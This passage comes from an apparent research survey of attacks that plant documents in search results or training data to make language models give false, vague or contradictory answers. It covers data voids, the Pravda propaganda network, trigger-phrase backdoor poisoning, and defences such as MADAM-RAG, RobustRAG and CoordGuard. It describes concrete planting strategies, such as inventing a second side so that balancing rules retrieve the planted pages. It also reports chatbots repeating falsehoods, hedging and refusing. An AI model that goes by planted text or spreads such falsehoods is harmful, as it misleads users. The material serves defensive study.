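The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the first row, every score is 1 away from the mean of 0, so the variance is 1, and which answer a person gets is a matter of chance. In the third row, everyone gets the same neutral reply, but the mean is the same as in the first. Variance and semantic entropy are both zero whether all ten answers are neutral or all ten are in favour, so neither can distinguish those cases. A test for confusion therefore needs to report the mean, the spread and the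 share of neutral answers.

Yang and colleagues report only the mean and its confidence interval. But because every score is +1, 0 or −1, the neutral share equals 1 − variance − mean², and the width of the interval gives a rough estimate of the variance. For Gemma-4-31B, another model they tested, the interval with the defence ran from −0.014 to +0.053 over 206 answers when the planted text argued against. That implies a variance of about 0.06 and a neutral share of about 94%, compared with roughly 53% without the defence.

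The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8, with the most planted text, gives these neutral shares:

| Planted text | No defence | Full defence |
|---|---|---|
| For | about 18% | about 57% |
| Against | about 27% | about 72% |

These estimates treat the answers as independent, whereas Yang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole topics. The true neutral shares are higher if answers on the same topic tend to agree, and lower if they tend to offset each other. For two of the undefended models, the calculation gives an impossible share below zero. The exact figures are therefore unreliable. However, the intervals narrowed so much that the defence probably worked largely by making answers neutral rather than by balancing the numbers for and against.

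On a contested question, a neutral answer may be the right result. Yang and colleagues also tested the defence without an attack, using GPT-5.4 to rate how well the answers covered the arguments. The average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 with the defence, and two human raters also saw an improvement. A neutral reply that explains both sides is useful, but it gets a score of 0, the same as an empty hedge.

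The study can't measure instability either, because its averages run over different questions. A system that always supports school uniforms and always opposes the death penalty is consistent, even though it takes different sides on different questions. Only repeated answers to the same question can show that a system is unstable. Yang and colleagues also left refusals out of the average and told the model in the prompt not to refuse, which is reasonable in a study of slant but not in a test for confusion.

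None of these studies was designed to produce indecision on contested questions. DEJA's results on financial advice come closest, since those questions often have no single right answer. MILLSTONE already includes balanced arguments and 90 answers to each question, so it would come close to a direct test if it allowed free-form replies and recorded which were neutral or empty.

### A second side for a settled question

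Balancing counters slant because it ensures that an answer includes the weaker side. An attacker can exploit this on a settled question by inventing a second side. Journalists call the result false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported claim as equal to a well-supported one.

Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. Large studies have found that they don't, and the 20 highest-ranked passages all report this. An attacker plants two pages claiming the opposite, which rank 30th and 40th. The model would never read them without the balancing rule, which makes the system search as far as rank 50 because it finds no passages for "yes" in the top 20. The system takes both planted pages, so the model reads two passages for each side, plus one more.

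The rule would have done no harm before the attack, because with nothing on the "yes" side, the system would have filled the empty places by rank. Once the planted pages exist, they only have to reach the top 50 instead of the top five. A page that merely claims there is a dispute might also benefit, because the classifier would probably label it neutral and it could take the fifth place.

The added instruction offers some protection, since the model is supposed to reflect disagreement only if the question is genuinely contested. But the same prompt restricts the model to the documents it receives, which are evenly divided in this example. A model might still recognize that one side has better evidence. Yang and colleagues can't show how often that would happen, because they chose only questions without a widely accepted answer.

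On some of Triedman and Shmatikov's issues, the models were unanimous before reading any arguments. On climate change, for example, all five models tested on the full set gave the same answer every time. The published results don't show how those answers changed when the models read equal numbers of arguments from each side, which would be useful evidence about false balance.

Instructing a model to stay neutral carries a similar risk. Gong and colleagues tested an instruction to stay neutral on a named topic. DiscourseFlip still shifted about 60% as many replies as it did without the instruction, partly because many of its questions didn't mention the topic directly. On a contested topic, the replies that did become neutral may have been an improvement. On a settled question, however, the same instruction might lead the model to withhold a well-supported answer even without an attack.

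To use balancing safely, an operator therefore has to decide first whether a question is really contested. Passages on both sides are not enough evidence, because an attacker can supply one of the sides.

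## Conflicting text on the open web and in training data

Nearly all the attacks described so far ran in closed collections, where the researchers could make sure the system searched the planted text. On the open web, the attacker has to get a search engine to index a page, which then has to compete with everything else on the subject. Competing is hard when thousands of good pages exist and much easier when there are almost none.

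### Subjects with few sources

A data void is a subject or search phrase for which a search engine finds little or no reliable material. Golebiewski and boyd described five kinds in 2019: breaking news, newly coined terms, terms that have fallen out of use, unusual names for familiar ideas, and loaded questions that serious publishers rarely address.

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Guerra, Jobe and colleagues created 56 voids of these five kinds. They invented mostly harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one web page supporting each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, and collected 504 answers. They took the pages down after the experiment.

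The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. In 144 answers the model used its content and linked to it, in five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the link. The result depended heavily on where the page was published:

| Site that hosted the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over six years old, with links from other sites | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
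| New, but submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New and not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who publishes pages on new sites and waits for search engines to find them would apparently achieve nothing within 25 days, the length of this test. Pages about breaking news did best, and pages that supported a conspiracy theory did worst, perhaps because loaded questions make models more careful. Guerra and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three models overall, but the models seem to differ in how they treat new sites. In the table, Gemini used pages on the old site about five times as often as pages on new sites, while ChatGPT used both about equally.

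These rates count every answer in which the page appeared, whether or not the model endorsed it. Of the 149 answers that used the planted content, 40 (26.8%) included a hedge or warning, for example that no other source confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated the material without either. When models used the content, they included a hedge or warning in 16% of answers to neutral questions and 41% of answers to sceptical ones. The page appeared almost as often in answers to sceptical questions (28%) as in answers to neutral ones (31%).

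### Why a void suits a single answer better

This test used one planted page with nothing to oppose it, so the attack was a single-answer one. An attacker who wants the model to withhold an answer gains little on a subject with no other sources, because the right answer is already that there is no reliable information. A confusion attack does damage only where honest sources exist, and those sources make it harder for a planted page to reach the model.

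The most practical targets are probably subjects with only a few genuine pages. For example, if only a harbour history and a travel guide give a date for the lighthouse at Tarnholt, two planted pages could easily rank beside them. Breaking news is probably another practical target, since early reports often conflict anyway.

Guerra and colleagues didn't test either situation directly. The closest case they tested was an unusual name for a familiar idea, such as "dual proof login" for two-factor authentication, where honest material exists under the usual name. Planted pages that used such names did slightly worse than average, but the difference could be due to chance.

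The researchers repeated their questions every day and took their final measurements once more than 80% of each model's results matched the previous run. Up to a fifth of the results could therefore still change between runs, so two people who asked the same question on different days might not both have seen the planted claim.

Real search results on better-covered subjects may contain less conflict than the experiments in earlier sections. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) summarizes her group's comparison of text from real searches with the artificial passages that researchers usually write. The real text rarely conflicted with a model's memory, and artificial datasets exaggerated the importance of such conflicts. Models also made heavy use of fact-checking articles, probably because these are direct and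 assertive. Both findings favour honest publishers over attackers, although neither comes from a web that someone was trying to poison.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to reach chatbots through the open web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based domains that republish pro-Kremlin material. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The sites have no search function and barely scroll properly, which suggests that human readers are not the main audience. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots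 rather than persuade people directly.

NewsGuard audits chatbots by asking them about claims it has found to be false. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports a March 2025 audit that covered only claims from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive answer in 18.2%. Two months later, according to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed on the network's claims 24% of the time, counting both false answers and failures to respond. If "inconclusive" and "failing to respond" mean the same thing, the failure rate fell from 51.7% to 24%.

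NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims from any source. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes the matching figures for refusals, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives all three rates for the month before. In the table, the debunking rates for the two August audits are simply what remains:

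| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's latest public overall rate is "more than 28%", for 11 chatbots and ten false claims, in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The report gives no refusal rate alongside that figure. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May 2026 but releases those results only on request.

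The monthly rates vary too much to show a trend. The combined rate of false answers and refusals was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a few unusually convincing ones could account for changes of this size.

Refusals fell by 31 points between the two August audits, while debunks rose by 14 and false answers by 17. The fall in refusals is large enough to take seriously, and it matters more for confusion attacks. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes it to developers giving chatbots web access and updating them to answer more questions. Answering more often therefore seems to have helped and harmed users about equally. The change also suggests that by 2025 an attacker who wanted a chatbot to refuse openly was working against the way developers had tuned their products.

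### Muddled answers

These audits don't show how many answers were vague, but a test from July 2026 comes closer. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true.

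To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin correctly, analyse the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these things was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled". On average, about three quarters of the chatbots' answers debunked the stories, and the rest were muddled or complete failures.

"Muddled" is the category in these audits closest to the results of a confusion attack, but it covers several different faults. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could find no official confirmation. That reply is closer to a self-contradictory answer than to a vague one, and a reader who stopped after the first paragraph would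 not have seen the caveat.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again because, he says, the second answer is usually better. If he is right, some of these bad answers come from a poor first attempt rather than a lack of good sources.

### The dispute over scale

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that the Pravda network had much effect. They criticized NewsGuard's March 2025 audit for publishing neither its full list of prompts nor its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the use of hostile prompts because some real users have an agenda or want help spreading a falsehood.

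Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on one day in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of the 21 came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the site to support a false claim.

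Three of the questions concerned well-known claims that major news organizations had debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to these questions cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations appeared in answers to questions about obscure details, and the researchers had taken five of those questions from NewsGuard. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the citations result from data voids and not from "grooming", the deliberate seeding of text for language models to absorb.

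The two explanations are more compatible than that conclusion implies. A void explains why a particular page reaches the model, but not why someone published it. Guerra and colleagues later showed that deliberate planting works in a void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they think such a network would concentrate on obscure subjects. Pravda instead translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the story.

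The evidence fits a middle position, in which the network's volume has little effect on major subjects but supplies pages on subjects nobody else has covered. A working paper described by NPR supports this view with its finding that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Blocking the network's sites may not be enough either. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The change can't have been complete, because Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues recorded in April.

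### Hedges as a by-product

The result in that study most relevant to confusion attacks comes from 30 answers in which a chatbot cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim. Most of these answers called the claim unverified or connected it with known disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports". So although the network pushed only one story, it led chatbots to treat a debunked claim as an open dispute in about ten answers, only 2% of the total. The scoring counted all of these as resistance to disinformation.

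Each prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" before the explanation, which probably kept the number low by preventing answers that were vague from the start.

Alyukov and colleagues also measured how often two runs of the same question led to different results. The runs differed on whether they supported the false claim in 3% to 4% of cases for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok and 17% for Gemini. An earlier study of older chatbots found disagreement of up to 53%. The new figures are encouraging, but the first three chatbots endorsed false claims so rarely that their runs could not have disagreed often. The measure would also not count cases where a chatbot firmly denied a claim in one run and reported conflicting accounts in the next, since neither answer supports the claim.

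### One line or several?

These audits and investigations found the same false claims repeated many times, but no campaign meant to make chatbots contradict themselves, hedge or refuse. NewsGuard found only 207 false claims behind the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles in 2024, an average of about 17,000 articles per claim if every article carried one. An attacker who wanted chatbots to give one particular answer would work this way. But audits that look for a known falsehood would have trouble detecting any other kind of campaign, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

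The idea that inconsistency can help a propagandist is older than chatbots. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016), a report by Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews for the US research organization RAND, described propaganda that is fast, repetitive and high in volume, with little commitment to truth or consistency. One of its examples is the series of explanations that Russian sources gave after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, with new accounts replacing those that failed. Paul and Matthews argued that volume and speed can make up for the credibility lost through contradictions.

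Their report concerns human audiences. A person may read five incompatible stories weeks apart and never compare them, whereas a chatbot that retrieves all five has them in one prompt, which makes the contradictions easier to detect. The chatbot might then treat the sources as unreliable, or it might list five versions and tell the user that the cause remains disputed. The second reply would achieve much of what the firehose was meant to, and would sound calmer and more credible than the propaganda itself.

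A campaign called Operation Overload came closer to deliberately trying to confuse, but it targeted people rather than language models. According to Alyukov and colleagues, it flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories.

### How training on both answers could divide a model

Text from the web can also end up in a model's training data, where it may affect answers even when the model doesn't search. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia, which many developers train on. It also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. That content may not have come from training, because a chatbot with web access could have found it by searching.

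Contradictory training text could leave a model divided because of how training works. A model learns to predict the next word, and training penalizes it for giving a low probability to the word that actually follows. Suppose that 70 documents date the Tarnholt lighthouse to 1887 and 30 date it to 1894. If p is the probability that the model gives to 1887 and the other year gets the rest, the average penalty is

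L = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.7. The model that fits the documents best therefore answers 1887 about seven times in ten and 1894 the other three, rather than always giving the more common date. Its semantic entropy (the spread of repeated answers over different meanings) is 0.61 nats.

Real models are more complicated because they also learn from the surrounding words. If the planted date appears mostly in tourist brochures and the true one in histories, a model can learn to give each date in the context where it usually appears. The answer would then stay the same when a user repeats one question, but change when another user words it differently. Developers also train models further after this stage, which can make them favour one answer more strongly.

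In this simple picture, the effect depends on the share of planted documents rather than their number. To reach a 30% share, an attacker would need nine documents against 20 genuine ones, but nearly 4,300 against 10,000, so obscure subjects are again the easiest targets.

A study in *Nature*, described by NPR, may show this kind of division on a large scale. Models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom, and the researchers attribute it to state influence over the text available in each language. The text in each language could be fairly consistent on its own, so no one had to plant contradictions to produce the difference.

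### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

DynamicQA, a dataset that Augenstein and her colleagues published in 2024, tests ordinary models for intra-memory conflict. Its questions cover static facts, which have one answer; temporal facts, which change over time; and disputable facts, which depend on a person's viewpoint. Training data should contain competing answers to temporal and disputable questions, so the researchers expected models to show more conflict on them.

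Researchers used semantic entropy to measure how much a model's answers varied in meaning when it had no document. They then gave it a passage with a competing answer and calculated a "coherent persuasion score", which estimates how far the passage shifted the meaning of the model's answers.

Contrary to what one might expect, passages shifted the models' answers more on static facts than on changing or disputed ones. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the passage more consistently than how well known the fact was.

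If conflict in the training data causes this resistance, a confusion attack on training could do lasting harm. The model would hold conflicting answers to a question, and a correct passage from a search would be less likely to resolve the conflict. But DynamicQA compared different facts, not models trained on different text. A model's answers about changing and disputed facts may resist correction for other reasons, such as the more varied ways people write about them. Augenstein also concludes that researchers need new measures of intra-memory conflict, so semantic entropy may not measure it well.

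### The 250-document result

One result suggests that poisoning a model's training may be easy. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen trigger phrase. Larger models needed hardly any more planted documents than smaller ones, although they had trained on far more clean text.

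The goal resembles that of a confusion attack, since gibberish is useless to the person who asked, but the mechanism is very different. The trigger phrase hardly occurred outside the planted documents, so the model learned no competing response to it from ordinary text. The phrase was, in effect, a data void within the training data. A planted claim about vaccines or a famous battle would have to compete with every ordinary document on the subject.

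The trigger also limits the damage. The models behaved normally without it, so an attacker would need users to type a phrase they have no reason to type. A confusion attack has to work on questions as users normally ask them. It also requires a different kind of learning. A model can learn to produce random text after a trigger without changing anything it has learned about the world, but an attacker who plants opposing viewpoints needs the model to treat two incompatible claims as comparably likely.

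An experiment on the confusion attack itself would train copies of one model on planted documents that give opposing accounts of a fact, varying the number of honest documents about it. If 250 planted documents made the model's answers as vague or contradictory with 10,000 honest documents as with 20, the attack's success would depend on the number of planted documents rather than their share, and even well-documented facts would be at risk. If the effect faded as the honest documents increased, attackers would be largely limited to obscure subjects, as they seem to be on the open web.

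## Defences that resolve or report conflict

A system that finds a contradiction in its passages can pick one answer, list the rival answers with their sources, or abstain. The best response depends on why the passages conflict. If the question is ambiguous, two legitimate passages may both be right, and the system should give both answers. If an attacker planted one of the passages, the system should reject its claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes the two situations, and MADAM-RAG, a method for handling them.

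### Ambiguity, misinformation and noise together

RAMDocs has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. One question is when Michael Jordan was born, and both 1963 (the basketball player) and 1956 (a professor) are correct. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each answer has one to three supporting documents from a web search.

Wang and colleagues then added as many as two documents with misinformation and as many as two with noise, which is irrelevant or low-quality text. They made the misinformation by replacing the right answer in a retrieved document with a plausible wrong one. The average question has 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer.

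In RAMDocs, a reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one, so a reply with one of two valid answers scores zero, as does a refusal. The score therefore measures how well a system resolves conflict, but not how often conflict makes its replies vague.

### How MADAM-RAG works

MADAM-RAG runs several instances of the same language model:

1. Each instance receives the question and one document, and answers from that document alone.
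2. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each instance reads the combined answer and explanation alongside its own document, and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The process stops when no instance changes its answer, or after three rounds. The aggregator then writes the final reply, which may contain several answers.

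Running a separate model instance on each document protects a valid answer that appears in only one document. When one prompt contains all the documents, the model may overlook that document or give the answer found in most of the others.

In an invented example, someone asks when Tarnholt station opened. The town has a railway station, which opened in 1871, and a lifeboat station, which opened in 1902. The system retrieves a railway history, a page by the lifeboat society, a review of the station café, and a planted page that dates the railway station to 1884.

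In the first round, the four instances return 1871, 1902, "no date given" and 1884. The aggregator should identify 1871 and 1902 as compatible, because they refer to different stations, and 1871 and 1884 as contradictory, because they refer to the same one.

In the second round, the input to the instance with the planted page includes another source's date, 1871. The instance might switch to that date, but its own document still gives 1884, and it has no access to the railway history. If no instance changes its answer, the debate ends with one document supporting each date.

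The ideal reply gives 1871 for the railway and 1902 for the lifeboats. But the aggregator needs a reason to prefer 1871 to 1884, such as better detail in the railway history or something the model learned in training. Without one, it might choose the wrong date or report a dispute. The debate separates the ambiguity from the contradiction fairly easily, but it adds no evidence about which railway date is correct.

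### Gains over ordinary RAG

Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with a standard prompt containing all the documents. They also used FaithEval, where documents conflict but only one answer is right, and AmbigDocs, which has several valid answers and no misinformation. The percentages of correct replies were:

| Model | FaithEval: standard | FaithEval: MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs: standard | AmbigDocs: MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs: standard | RAMDocs: MADAM-RAG |
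|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Gains were 16 to 19 points on FaithEval but only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, where ambiguity and misinformation occur together. About two thirds or more of the replies on RAMDocs still failed.

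Another test used 200 questions, each with two valid answers and one document supporting each answer. Wang and colleagues added one, two and then three documents supporting the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for both the standard prompt and Astute RAG, a method that checks passages against the model's own knowledge. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it stayed higher than theirs at every level. The false documents all agreed, so this test was closer to a single-answer attack than to a confusion attack.

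MADAM-RAG's main strength may also help an attacker. When more documents supported one valid answer than the other, the method kept the less common answer more reliably than the standard prompt did. A single planted document benefits in the same way, since it has its own model instance in every round.

### Indecision without an attack

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5 mini and tested it on 921 items from Natural Questions, with ten passages each. With no planted text, ordinary RAG answered 92.0% correctly and MADAM-RAG only 56.6%. MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, usually because it offered competing answers without choosing, which is the kind of result a confusion attack aims to produce.

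Korn then planted one document per question claiming that the sources for the true answer were out of date. Among the questions each system had answered correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on 81.9% with ordinary RAG, 45.5% with MADAM-RAG, and 43.8% with a search agent that could look up more passages. Without an attack, the search agent had answered 92.4% of the questions correctly.

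Korn warns that the rebuilt version may understate how well the method works, because it used a different model and its instances received each other's raw replies instead of the aggregator's summary. The passages used may also affect the results. About 70% of the documents in RAMDocs support a valid answer, whereas ordinary searches often return only one or two that do. With ordinary searches, most instances would have nothing useful to contribute, and the aggregator could wrongly treat their failure to answer as doubt.

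Extracting each document's answer can also fail. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a Chinese-English follow-up, uses a program to group the extracted answers before combining them. It beat single-prompt systems on documents written to a template but did worse on more natural text.

### An attack on conflict resolution itself

In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an attack designed to target systems that look for contradictions. The planted document avoids contradicting what the system probably accepts as fact, and presents the false answer as a later development. The attack aims to produce a single false answer, but the results also show how often the replies were undecided.

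The PURPOSE attack targeted three defences, MADAM-RAG, Astute RAG and FaithfulRAG. FaithfulRAG checks individual facts in the passages against the model's knowledge. In tests of these defences with five models and three question sets, PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 combinations. Its average success rate was 9.7 points above that of the strongest earlier attack.

The published rates make it possible to work out what MADAM-RAG did with each question. These are the results on 100 items from Natural Questions. The first two columns give accuracy without an attack, and the other four give the outcomes under attack:

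| Model | Ordinary RAG, clean | MADAM-RAG, clean | True answer only | False answer only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 74% | 39% | 30% | 27% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 62% | 30% | 39% | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 59% | 50% | 18% | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 48% | 28% | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 36% | 23% | 11% | 10% | 56% |

The clean results support Korn's finding, but only for some models. Debate did not lower Llama's accuracy, but it halved GPT-5.2's. Most of GPT-5.2's "neither" replies, which include refusals, were probably unrelated to the attack.

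The attack was meant to make the models give a false answer, but about a quarter of the replies from Llama and DeepSeek instead treated both the correct and the false answer as plausible.

Under attack, Astute RAG's accuracy on the same questions fell only from 89% to 84% with GPT-5.2, but from 89% to 40% with DeepSeek. Checking passages against the model's memory can evidently work well, although it would help less on obscure questions that the model can't answer from memory.

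### Answering from separate passages and counting the results

A system can limit the damage from a contradiction without detecting it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. It then combines the answers by a rule that limits the influence of any one group. Unlike MADAM-RAG, RobustRAG doesn't have the model revise each answer after reading the others.

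The simplest version counts each passage's answer as one vote. If the honest passages give the leading answer a margin of more than k′ votes, k′ planted passages can't change the winner, whatever they contain. In the Tarnholt lighthouse example, two honest passages support 1887 and the engineering article adds no vote, so 1887 leads by two. One planted passage can't change the result, but two that both give 1894 would produce a tie.

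The attacker in that example planted two different dates, 1894 and 1879, so each false date gets one vote and 1887 wins with two. A plain vote should therefore resist rival falsehoods better than it resists the same number of passages supporting one falsehood. It should also limit the effect of a passage that only alleges a dispute, because that passage affects just one of the separate answers. Both points are inferences from the design, as Xiang and colleagues didn't test either kind of confusion attack.

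Free-text answers are harder to count, so one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate replies, counts each keyword once per reply, and discards those that appear in too few replies. The model then writes its answer from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

Xiang and colleagues can prove a minimum quality for some answers. They call a defence τ-robust on a question if

M(r′, a) ≥ τ

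for every reply r′ that the attacker could cause with up to k′ planted passages. M scores the reply against the correct answer a. For questions with one right answer, τ is 1 if the reply will be correct under any such attack, and 0 if there is no guarantee. Because this covers all possible planted text, it includes text written to cause vagueness.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer 38% correctly under attack. Most of the tests allowed one planted passage among ten and used models that are now old. The guarantee also requires more useful honest passages than planted ones, which is not the case for many obscure subjects.

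Counting can also drop legitimate answers that few documents support. If three documents give a date for the railway station and one gives a date for the lifeboat station, a vote returns only the railway date. The keyword version could keep both dates, but only if each appeared in enough replies.

### Comparing a document with the model's memory

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TCR, a system that handles conflict more explicitly. TCR calculates three scores: whether the retrieved text is on the right subject, whether it is factually consistent, and how well the model could answer without it. To separate the first two, Ye and colleagues trained one text encoder to place contradictory statements about a subject close together and another to place them far apart. TCR converts the three scores into a learned signal at the start of the prompt.

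Models replaced their own answer with the document's in about 42% of cases when the third number was below 0.3, but in only 4% when it was above 0.7. TCR handles context-memory conflict sensibly, but it doesn't compare one passage with another, so it would have no direct way to choose between 1887 and 1894 for the lighthouse.

TCR also detected conflicts better than a plain prompt, with an F1 score of 84.3 against 71.2 out of 100. Ye and colleagues claim that TCR also reduced the rate at which misleading documents override correct knowledge by 29.3 points. Their results table marks lower values of this measure as better, but it gives 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for the plain prompt with Llama-3-8B on one question set. Reversing the label would put TCR ahead by 42.4 points, not 29.3, so the claim needs checking.

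### Finding coordinated passages by their similarity

An attacker who plants several passages usually makes them all relevant to the same question, so they tend to resemble each other. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for the 2027 Web Conference, use this to detect them. Their system, CoordGuard, gives each pair of retrieved passages a weight:

W(i, j) = S(i, j) × min(sᵢ, sⱼ)

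S is the similarity between the two passages, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their similarities to the question. If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the question, their weight is 0.54. CoordGuard links pairs whose weight is unusually high for that set of passages, scores each linked group, and can remove the highest-scoring group before the model answers.

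In the main test, the attacker planted three passages per question that supported the same false answer. When at least one of these passages reached the model, always removing the highest-scoring group cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because honest passages about the same fact also resemble each other. Removing a group only if its score was unusually high kept accuracy without an attack at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks through.

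Stopping the attacker's answer often failed to restore the correct one. On questions where the undefended system gave the attacker's answer, removing the group led to the correct answer in 21.0% of cases, the attacker's answer in 12.2%, another answer in 60.8% and an abstention in 6.0%. Replacing the deleted text with other relevant passages raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%, but Li and colleagues had made sure the replacements contained no planted text.

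### Can it see passages written to disagree?

Li and colleagues partly tested this by planting three passages, each with a different wrong answer. CoordGuard still found a linked group on 94.4% of questions, slightly more often than when the passages agreed (92.1%). CoordGuard measures whether passages are about the same subject, not whether they give the same answer, so disagreement alone doesn't hide the planted passages.

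The test didn't show whether users then got a useful answer. The attack success rate, which fell from 35.6% to 9.5%, counted only one of the three wrong answers, and the results don't include a count of vague replies. The honest and planted passages about the lighthouse probably all resemble each other, since they differ mainly in the date. The filter might therefore remove all four dated passages and leave only the engineering article, which has no date. This is an inference, but if it is right, the model would have no date to give and the attack would succeed.

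A single planted passage is harder to detect because there is no second one to match it with. CoordGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 54.3% to 6.7% when two planted passages supported a false answer, but only from 48.4% to 21.3% when one did. It may have caught some of the single passages by removing them along with similar genuine ones. DEJA plants only one document per question, so it would probably also be harder to detect, but Li and colleagues didn't test it.

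In the same experiments, Li and colleagues ran RobustRAG as a simple vote among five passages. The attack succeeded on 22.8% of questions when one planted passage reached the model and on 59.1% when three did. Three agreeing passages form a majority of five, so the vote favours the attacker.

### Picking, listing or abstaining

Each response has a different cost depending on whether the disagreement is honest:

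| Response | If the disagreement is honest | If an attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | May hide a valid answer or a real dispute | Restores the true answer, or gives the false one with confidence |
| List rivals with their sources | Lets the reader compare them | Keeps the true answer visible but makes the false one look credible |
| Abstain | Withholds information the sources contain | Blocks the false answer but gives a confusion attacker a refusal |

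RobustRAG picks an answer by vote, and TCR steers the model towards either the document or its own memory. MADAM-RAG can list several answers. CoordGuard leaves the response to the model but may remove the evidence for one or both sides. Among the earlier defences, evidence balancing is meant to produce a two-sided reply, and the conflict-aware score is used to abstain on risky questions. Warnings to search agents helped some models recover answers but made others refuse more often.

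Korn considers a reply that presents both answers safer than one that gives none, because the first still contains the truth. He accepts that the opposite could be true where people might act on any answer they are shown. For a confusion attack, his ranking holds only if the reply states the competing answers, since a vague reply contains no answer.

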